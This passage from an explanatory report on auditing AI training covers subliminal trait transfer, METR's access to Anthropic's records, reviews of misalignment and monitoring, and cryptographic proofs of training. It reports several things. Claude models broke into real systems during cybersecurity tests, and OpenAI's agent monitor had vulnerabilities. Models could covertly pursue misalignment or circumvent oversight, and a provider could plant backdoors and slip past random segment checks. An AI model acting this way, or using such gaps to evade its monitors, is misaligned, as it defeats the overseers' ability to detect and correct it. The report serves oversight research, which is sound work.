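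Researchers have also debated whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. Most experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on instead of changing every weight freely. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect vanished with full fine-tuning and depended on the hidden instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions used in its training, but in only 12.9% without them.

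Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that LoRA makes a large difference. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, and a student with the smallest possible LoRA add-on did so 87% of the time. But full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues produced the effect with full fine-tuning in a small model. The title of Nief and colleagues' paper therefore overstates the finding, though they were right that the effect can be fragile.

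Abilities can pass from teacher to student in the same way as preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. A student built on the same model trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. It then counted letters better than a control student, which scored 26.6%, but remained far below the teacher. A student built on a different model gained nothing. Someone searching the first student's training data for the cause of its improvement would have found no examples of letter counting.

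Traits could pass on this way when a provider has a model write training data for a successor built on the same base. The experiments show that an examiner needs to know which model wrote the data and what instructions it had, because the text may not reveal either. They don't show how often traits pass on in commercial training, where the data is far more varied.

Sometimes a model picks up a trait from the way its training data was selected. Feng and colleagues describe a method that starts with an existing collection of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. It keeps the pairs whose preferred answer looks more attractive to a model told, for example, to love owls. The people who wrote the answers may have had no interest in owls, and an examiner who saw only the selected pairs might find nothing odd about them. A record of the selection method would reveal the preference for owls.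 In October 2026, Anthropic also found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Weights can reveal traits that are not visible in the training data. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained 30 student models on numbers from teacher models that favoured a particular animal or colour. They then measured how much of each student's weight update pointed in the original model's direction for each of 12,688 English words. The right word ranked first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the students of teachers that favoured cats, the top word was "kitten".

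The same researchers tried to identify the trait from how likely the students were to give each of 30 answers, which takes only grey-box access. When they compared these likelihoods with the original model's, the right answer ranked first for 5 of the 30 students. Using the weights, it ranked first for 25. White-box access clearly worked better, but the test involved one simple trait per model and the white-box method required the original weights as well as the new ones.

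### What records add

AuditBench gave its agent no training data, code or notes from the developers, so its results don't show how much this outside-the-box access would help. Casper and colleagues give several reasons to expect that it would. An auditor who knew that a provider's human raters came from an unrepresentative group, for example, would know which social biases to test for. If a provider said it had fixed a fault, an auditor with the old weights, the new weights and the data used for the repair could check whether the fix was superficial. Audits of widely used training sets have already found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked.

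But records contain only what somebody wrote down. If an AI agent rewrites part of the training code and an engineer clicks "approve", the log will show the click. To find out whether the engineer understood the change, an auditor would have to ask, and perhaps have the engineer explain it line by line.

### Does an auditor need to know why?

Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejects each of their five objections to black-box audits in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe.

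Casper and colleagues first object that a system has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter. O'Neil answers that instead of guessing, she uses all the historical data she can get from the company, which shows how the system treated real people. Another objection is that a system can pass tests for discrimination while reasoning in a biased way. She answers that the reasoning doesn't matter as long as the system passes consistently. She accepts that black-box methods can't separate a system's parts, explain its decisions reliably or do much to help fix it, but says none of this is an auditor's job. She says an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and that an auditor who was also paid to fix the problems would have a reason to find only fixable ones.

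Her strongest point is that people harmed by a system have a complaint even if they can't explain how it works inside. If a hospital's software gives Black patients worse care, the hospital's records of past decisions are better evidence than any set of invented test cases. AuditBench also gives her some support, since black-box tools beat most white-box tools at finding planted behaviour.

But O'Neil's audits use historical data about how a system treated people. Casper and colleagues class such information about deployment as outside-the-box access, not black-box access. Regulators can demand this data and clients can provide it, but someone who can only type questions into a chatbot has nothing comparable. The two sides are closer on this point than they sound, because both want auditors to see more than prompts and answers.

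Their remaining disagreement depends largely on what the audit is for. If the aim is to find out how the system harmed users, good records of outcomes may be enough, without any access to the weights. An audit of how a provider makes its models has to establish where the data came from, what the provider changed and whether it could reverse the change. O'Neil leaves such questions to the people who fix the system. But they are the whole point of the audit for an outsider who wants to know whether the improvement process is under control, and Casper and colleagues are right that outsiders can't answer them by prompting the model.

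Even an audit of harm sometimes requires internal access, because past outcomes are a poor guide to a replacement model introduced last week or to a hidden behaviour that nobody has yet triggered.

The table sets the four questions from the start of this report against the three kinds of access.

| Question | Black-box access | White-box access | Outside-the-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model changed? | Often yes, though small changes escape and the cause stays unclear | Yes for the weights, by comparing two copies, but not for filters or hidden instructions around them | Yes, with the date and the reason, if the provider logs its changes |
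| How fast is it improving? | Roughly, though release delays and picking the best of many variants distort the estimate | Little more, unless the provider also shares versions it hasn't released | Much more accurately, using training dates, internal test results and the number of variants tested |
| What caused the improvement? | Rarely, though planted texts can show that the provider used certain data | Partly, since weight updates can reveal simple traits but not where they came from | Often in outline, from data, computing and staffing records, but measuring each cause takes experiments |
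| Is the process under control? | A bad result can show a failure of control, but a good one shows little | It can expose hidden behaviour that the provider missed, but not whether staff could stop or reverse a change | This gives the best evidence, from approvals, past reversals, drills and interviews, if the records are complete and honest |

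## What did evaluators learn when a provider opened its records?

In 2026 Anthropic let an outside group, METR, study some of its records to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, whose work equaled that of about two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen of Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's own list of the data, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was helping, and its forecasts for a future model.

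Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. This reversed an ordinary outsider's position, since METR could read the models' scores and talk to people who could explain them, but couldn't prompt the models.

METR usually works with much less. For its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 1, 2026), it relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests through the API.

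### How much faster?

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project agreed. The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| What METR compared | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
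| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Because the interval starts at 1.5, a few lucky scores are unlikely to explain the whole speed-up. But the interval accounts for chance under only one method of analysis. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as chance.

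One such choice is whether to treat a big improvement as a jump or as part of a steeper trend. On METR's graph, Anthropic's recent models gain about 29 points a year, which puts the earlier rate at about 15. If progress had stayed at 15 points a year, but one model had added a one-time gain of 9 points halfway through the year, a straight line fitted through evenly spaced scores would rise by 28.5 points a year, or 1.9 times the old rate. A forecaster would want to know which happened, because a steeper trend continues, whereas a jump may never be repeated.

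METR offered two explanations for why the figure of 1.4 is so much lower than 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are the misleading ones.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, suggests another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, and then by a similar factor. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later. This would help explain the 1.4, because OpenAI's models were already improving at the faster rate for most of METR's baseline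 period.

These estimates also cover only tasks with clear answers. METR was uncertain how closely the estimates track broader abilities, and noted that models were nearing the maximum score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

The evidence is good for some acceleration but much weaker for a full doubling. METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

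### What the dates and computing data added

The internal scores helped show whether the jump at Mythos was a one-off. METR had scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and these kept rising faster than the old trend after the jump. The public models' scores alone could still fit a single jump, with progress otherwise at the old pace.

An unreleased model has no launch date, so METR placed it on the graph at the day most Anthropic employees got access. An error in this date could easily distort the result. At 29 points a year, dating a model two months too late makes it look almost 5 points worse than it should for its date, which is about four months of progress at the old rate.

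METR saw how much computing Anthropic had used for training, which helped it separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing. Outsiders can't do this from scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the acceleration. If METR was right, Anthropic's methods must have been improving faster.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, points out an ambiguity in this finding. It may mean only that training compute was not doubling any faster than before. That would still leave room for Mythos to have used far more computing than the smaller Opus models released around the same time, and for some of its lead to come from size. METR's compute figures would presumably resolve this, but readers don't have them.

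### Is AI responsible for most of the speed-up?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It called this estimate substantially uncertain, and thought that other factors had probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

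METR had staffing records and interviews, but no experiment that could separate the work of people from the work of agents. The 80% figure is an informed opinion, and METR presented it that way. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, calculated what it would imply. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she starts from the idea that effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates (measured in logarithms) add up. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the overall rate requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

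2 + (growth from computing) / (growth from methods)

This factor is 2.5 if computing had contributed half as much growth as methods, and 3 if the two had contributed equally. Cotra gets the same range, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour if computing for experiments follows its previous trend. Making discoveries two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times as much, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive.

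The match between ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on assuming that labour counts for half of the research process. Tripling the rate of discovery would take 27 times as much labour if that share were a third, and about five times as much if it were two thirds. Employees' estimates of their own productivity are also unreliable, a problem METR had raised with Anthropic that spring. Still, Cotra's calculation shows why a doubling of progress would be a large claim, because AI would have to multiply researchers' work by much more than two.

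### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. The conclusions did depend on such material, and METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

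Readers can still check part of the argument. METR published the AECI scores on a graph, and dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw it with different trend lines. A line that jumped at Mythos and then rose 1.63 times as steeply as before fitted the points quite well. Dprkay suspects that Anthropic was moving at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently, but also thinks the error bars are so wide that the pattern could be noise. Readers can also compare METR's graph with Epoch's public index, as nostalgebraist did, and test Cotra's arithmetic with other assumptions.

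Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. They also can't see the information needed to judge nostalgebraist's alternative, such as how much computing Anthropic put into reinforcement learning and when. In one interview that METR quoted, an Anthropic researcher evidently favoured an explanation for the trend other than AI, but the report gives it only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

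The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters even more for forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A reader who suspects that a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow progress can't tell whether METR examined that possibility properly.

Anthropic's stated reason, that the details could speed up other developers, serves the company commercially, but it is also a reasonable safety concern. Still, it may not justify leaving a possible cause entirely unidentified. A broad description, such as "more reinforcement learning" or "better data", might reveal little that competitors don't already suspect.

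When a provider's numbers are public, readers can weigh competing explanations against them, as a later dispute about OpenAI shows. On November 24, METR published an analysis of OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text, which showed a sudden improvement. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explained it. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its improvement around March 2026 could reflect two years of human research taking effect at once, followed by larger training runs. Gw does not claim to know this, but thought METR should have included it as a hypothesis.

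### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company wrote privately. METR had been reviewing the company's statements about automated research since the spring. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

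Much of that evidence came from a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating research in a key field.

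The report also drew on internal evaluations and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which readers could see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic shared some of this material with METR. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the report, but it recommended that the company report more indicators that could give early warning of faster progress.

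The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

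METR was right about this. The public statement was consistent with an estimate of 1.97, but it would have been equally consistent with 1.2. Readers would naturally have assumed that Anthropic was some distance from doubling, when the company thought it might already have passed that point. The private report also gave a reason to think the true figure was lower, so publishing both statements would have been more informative and fairer to Anthropic.

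The factor of two matters because Anthropic had made it a threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, describes "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

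Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said more cautiously that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

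The estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is too imprecise to settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. It is also uncertain how much of the acceleration came from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of it and the contributions are additive, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level. Because the threshold is meant to give early warning, the sensible course is to act as though Anthropic has reached it, without waiting for agreement on a precise figure.

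### Low risk, for now

METR also reviewed the August Risk Report's section on whether Anthropic's models might act against people's wishes in high-stakes settings. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight.

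Anthropic's argument has eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Later claims are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

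This is much less reassuring than plain agreement, because METR's other assessment suggests that Anthropic's models are outgrowing those limits faster than before. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring, one of the main ways it keeps control of its models, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

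Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the acceleration assessment, for which METR had far better access. An evaluator with more access has more to report, including more that the company wants to keep secret.

Preparing records for outsiders can help a company find incidents it missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic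 then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Outside evaluators have also tested a provider's controls directly. Bot Mutiny reports that during a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and the safety group Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal AI agents up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in actual use, but METR has not verified this. Outsiders can learn from such an exercise whether the company would be likely to notice if its own agents misbehaved, which they could not learn by testing ChatGPT.

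### Should evaluators work inside the company?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to make this kind of access routine. On September 12 he called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to confirm that they were doing so. According to Krywko, Amodei said that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Brinsa cites an October Reuters report that Anthropic had given METR employee-level access to its models.

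Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, called Amodei's idea of what was needed "extremely naive". He thinks a million documents are no use to auditors unless they can also talk to people. METR's work partly meets this objection, since Anthropic's researchers helped it interpret the numbers. But Chiodo also wants an audit team to include an expert for every role on the development team, and a group equivalent to two and a half people is far too small for that at a company the size of Anthropic.

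He also worries that evaluators who work beside a company's staff and drink with them on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". METR's disclosures show that the risk is real. One member of its team had talked to Anthropic about a job, received an offer and declined it, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. Anthropic paid METR nothing for the assessment, but METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

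In its published results so far, METR has criticised the company's evidence, said the company might have crossed its own threshold, and told readers how much information they were missing. This is some evidence that evaluators can stay independent, but it covers only a few months and one unusually determined group. Other evaluators might be more easily won over, and nothing forces a company to choose a strict one.

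The right to redact is the harder problem. Chiodo thinks that a company which reserves this right from the start has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects companies to decide redactions on political and commercial grounds. In METR's case, Amodei seems to have kept his promise not to suppress unfavourable findings, since several unflattering conclusions appeared. But a company can publish a conclusion and still withhold the information people would need to challenge it.

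In September, before METR's assessment came out, Cotra argued for publishing that evidence. She thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to verify. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the interpretation of the evidence for themselves.

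She expects three benefits. Companies could learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them. Scientists elsewhere, who would suffer from a disaster but gain less from moving fast, could help set standards. And outsiders could tell careful evaluators from friendly ones. Her example is METR's August investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. METR withheld its prompts and code but described its methods and evidence so fully that, for a careful reader, "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

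Nobody could say that of the acceleration assessment, and Cotra herself had to take the reasons for its 80% on trust. Part of the difficulty is that publishing why Anthropic's research is going faster may help its competitors speed up too, whereas publishing how it monitors its agents may make them safer. Cotra's proposal is therefore easier to apply to safeguards than to the causes of progress. To get at the secret material, Mowshowitz favours having Congress demand the full report from Anthropic.

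Some of the information needed to verify a slowdown may be less sensitive than a company's methods for improving its models. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between improving capabilities and safety work. Competitors would learn little about how to build a better model from a rough percentage, but it would help show whether the company was doing what its chief executive had called for. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

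## Can technical proofs or disclosure rules fill the gap?

Readers of METR's reports have to trust METR, because they can't see the records behind its conclusions. In principle, a provider could prove some fact about its training in a way outsiders can check, without revealing its data or weights. Governments can also order companies to disclose information.

### A training record that someone can check

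Many of these proofs start from a training transcript. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, defines a transcript as the run's settings, its training data in the order the model saw it, and information recorded during training, such as snapshots of the weights. The settings include the random seed, which fixes the run's random choices. The transcript almost completely determines the final weights, so a verifier could repeat the training and check whether it produces the same model. But this would take as much computation as the original run, and a provider is unlikely to hand over its data.

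A check that takes less computation uses cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with that hash. A provider can therefore commit to a dataset by handing over the dataset's hash. This reveals almost nothing about the data, but if the provider later swaps in other data, the new hash won't match the original.

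Suppose the imaginary provider from earlier wants to prove how it trained its autumn version. It could follow these steps:

1. Before training, it hashes the data, code and settings, and gives the hashes to a verifier.
2. During training, it saves the weights at regular intervals and commits to each saved version in the same way. The stretch between two saved versions is a segment.
3. After the provider has committed to the segments, the verifier picks some of them at random.
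4. For each one, the provider reveals the starting weights and the data. The verifier checks them against the hashes, reruns the segment, and compares the result with the weights the provider committed to.

A provider with a million saved versions can send a single hash that covers them all. It hashes each version, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash is left. Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree. To reveal one version later and prove it was in the original set, the provider supplies that version and about 20 of the intermediate hashes.

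The rerun won't match exactly, because of the small rounding differences between machines that also affect a chatbot's answers. The verifier therefore compares the mismatch with the distance that the weights moved during the segment:

error = ‖rerun end weights − committed end weights‖ / ‖committed end weights − starting weights‖

The double bars mean distance. If the error is below a small tolerance, the segment passes.

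### What 300 checks can find

The reasoning is the same as for a model's rare failures. If a share s of the segments is false, the chance that k random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 1% of segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. That chance hardly depends on the length of the run. In a run of 30,000 segments, 300 checks would take about 1% of the computing used for training.

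The same 300 checks are much worse at finding rare problems. If 0.1% of segments are false, the checks have a 26% chance of finding one. If a single segment in 30,000 is false, the chance is 1%. One segment could be enough to do harm, because about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, and a dishonest provider or an intruder could put them all in one segment. Random checks are good evidence that most of a run went as declared, but they can easily miss a small, deliberate change.

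The idea of rerunning segments comes from proof-of-learning (2021). Its inventors proposed a rule for choosing which segments to check, but other researchers then found ways to forge transcripts that passed, in some cases with less work than honest training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposed rerunning a small sample of segments and checking all of them with tests that need little computation. One test relies on memorisation. A model usually predicts text a little better just after training on it, so the verifier can check whether each saved version does unusually well on the data it had supposedly just seen.

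*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that commits each pass through the data with a single hash, then picks segments to rerun using a random number generated only after the commitment. It was tested on 2,700 training runs, including some with reversed training updates or mislabelled data and some that were invented, and rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. The paper also tests whether statistics about each training step can reveal cheating, which would avoid most of the rerunning. These statistics exposed sufficiently strong tampering, but only reruns exposed invented runs that replayed statistics from genuine ones.

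The networks in the experiment had between 100,000 and 500,000 weights, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would work on a leading language model. Storage alone would be a problem, because each saved version of a model with a trillion weights would take up at least two terabytes, and 30,000 of them would need at least 60 petabytes. If the verifier draws the segments to check as training proceeds, the provider can delete the rest. But if the verifier has promised exactly 300 checks, the provider can count them and cheat safely once they run out. The verifier could instead give every segment an independent 1% chance of being checked, so that the provider never knows when the checks are over.

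### Proofs that hide the data

Rerunning a segment exposes its data to the verifier, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing the reruns in a data centre that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for a trusted data centre, because they let a provider convince anyone that it carried out a specified calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used.

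Suppose the provider claims that a billion hidden numbers add up to a certain total. The verifier can check this with a method called sumcheck, in which it sends random numbers and the provider answers each with a short formula. Each exchange halves the size of the problem, so 30 exchanges are enough for a billion terms. A provider that lied about the total would escape detection only if a false formula happened to match the true one at a random point, which is extremely unlikely. Training consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of this kind.

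The provider does far more work than the verifier because the proof must account for every intermediate value in the calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that a prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for one step of fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion weights. The prover could run on one 80-gigabyte chip only because it handled the model's layers one at a time.

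Researchers have therefore proved narrower things as models got larger. Kaizen (2024) proves complete training steps, but only on an image network with 10 million weights, and proving each step takes almost 15 minutes. *VeriLoRA* (2025) leaves the main model frozen and proves only the training of a small add-on. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests only the finished model and doesn't prove any training steps. The provider commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the provider proves how well the model predicts it.

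| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | A complete training step | 10 million weights | 882 seconds per step |
| *VeriLoRA* | A fine-tuning step that changes only an add-on | 13 billion weights | About 2 to 4 minutes per step |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on 512 tokens of text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds, for the parts they measured |

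The 13-billion-weight models in the last two rows are the largest that Xia and colleagues list for any proof about training. At around four minutes a step, proving 10,000 fine-tuning steps one after another would take about four weeks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds a step, or two to four days for 10,000 steps. Its method can combine all the steps into one certificate that a laptop checks in about an eighth of a second.

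Proving a complete pretraining run is far from practical. The VeriLoRA proof takes about a thousand times as long as the training step it verifies. If that ratio held for a complete run, a company that trained a model for three months would need about 250 years to prove it on the same hardware. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so Liang and colleagues use a rounded copy of the weights, and the model in the proof differs slightly from the one the company runs.

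Their method proves less but would be useful much sooner. The provider has to fix the weights before it learns the questions, so it can't train on the questions or pick whichever candidate does best on them. That would rule out two of the explanations for the imaginary provider's rise from 60% to 70%. But the result is still only a test score, with the same limits as any other.

ZkAudit, another system from 2024, is closer to what an author or regulator would want. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the provider first proves that a committed dataset produced the committed weights. Auditors can then request the result of any calculation they specify, such as a check for whether a particular book is in the data. This would settle a question that membership inference can answer only with a guess, but the system's published costs are for an image network with 3.5 million weights.

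### Chips that sign what they ran

Hardware can provide evidence much faster. Some chips have a protected area that records a hash of the program running inside it and signs the hash with a key that the chip's owner can't read. A verifier who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature, but anyone who extracts the key can forge signatures for any program. Xia and colleagues describe this method as fast, but only as trustworthy as the chip's maker and design.

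The same approach could cover a whole training run. Under one proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, each chip would occasionally save a signed snapshot of its memory, which holds a small part of the model's weights. A verifier could then check that the declared transcript leads to those snapshots. The paper's 2025 estimate was that this would take one to five years.

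Signed snapshots could also help show whether the provider trained anything else, which a proof about a single run can't do. If every chip in a data centre keeps a log, a secret run should leave snapshots that fit none of the declared transcripts. The verifier would still need a complete list of the company's chips, including any it rents.

### What a correct proof leaves open

A proof covers only the run the provider declares and the property the proof states. The imaginary provider could train forty candidates, prove how it trained the best one, and say nothing about the others. Nguyen and colleagues say their own system has this limit, since it checks that a run followed its declared recipe but not how the provider chose that recipe.

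Proofs about training data leave the same gap. A provider could have a secret model write the text for its declared training run, and a proof would correctly confirm that the run used that text. As the experiments with owl-loving models show, inspecting the text may not reveal which traits it passes on.

A proof also doesn't show that the training was a good idea. OpenAI could have proved that it carried out every step of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o as intended, including its use of the thumbs-up signal, and the model would still have been sycophantic. Google could have proved that its faulty penalty ran as the code specified.

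Proofs are more useful for keeping out unauthorised influence, which is one part of control over the process. If the company hashes its approved data and code before training starts, any later change by an intruder or an AI agent will produce a mismatch. The company benefits from this even if no outsider checks the hashes. But if an agent wrote harmful code and an engineer approved it without understanding it, the hashes will still match.

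A transcript ends with the finished weights, so customers would need another proof to show that those weights answered their question. Proofs of single answers have improved quickly. An earlier system needed almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed one long prompt. According to Xia and colleagues, the company Attestable now reports proving 53 tokens a second on Google's 31-billion-weight Gemma 4. If that speed carries over to larger models, providers could soon prove that they serve the model they advertise, long before they can prove how they trained it.

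### What companies must disclose

Disclosure laws can require providers to report facts that no proof covers, such as recent failures, and they don't need new mathematics. The main American example is California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties. Developers covered by the law must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The list does not include disclosing training data, and a separate California law, AB 2013, requires only a high-level summary of training datasets.

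The law does cover internal use, which outsiders otherwise hear little about. As Chan and colleagues note, a large developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The public can read the framework, which describes the company's approach, but the company sends its findings to the state's Office of Emergency Services in a confidential summary of its internal-use assessments. CalMatters notes that these assessments are exempt from public records requests.

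Incident reports are exempt too. Large developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A report must give the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. The state may share it with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other agencies. Officials who want to know the cause will probably have to ask for more information.

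Late amendments also weakened the law. According to a California Assembly committee's list, legislators limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under the first change, a company that catches a dangerous fault during training may not have to tell anyone. This matters for judging control, because near misses often reveal more about a process than rare disasters do.

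SB 53 may do more for the quality of what companies already publish. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the amendments exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. But a company can leave out much without making a false statement. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, highlighted this admission in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

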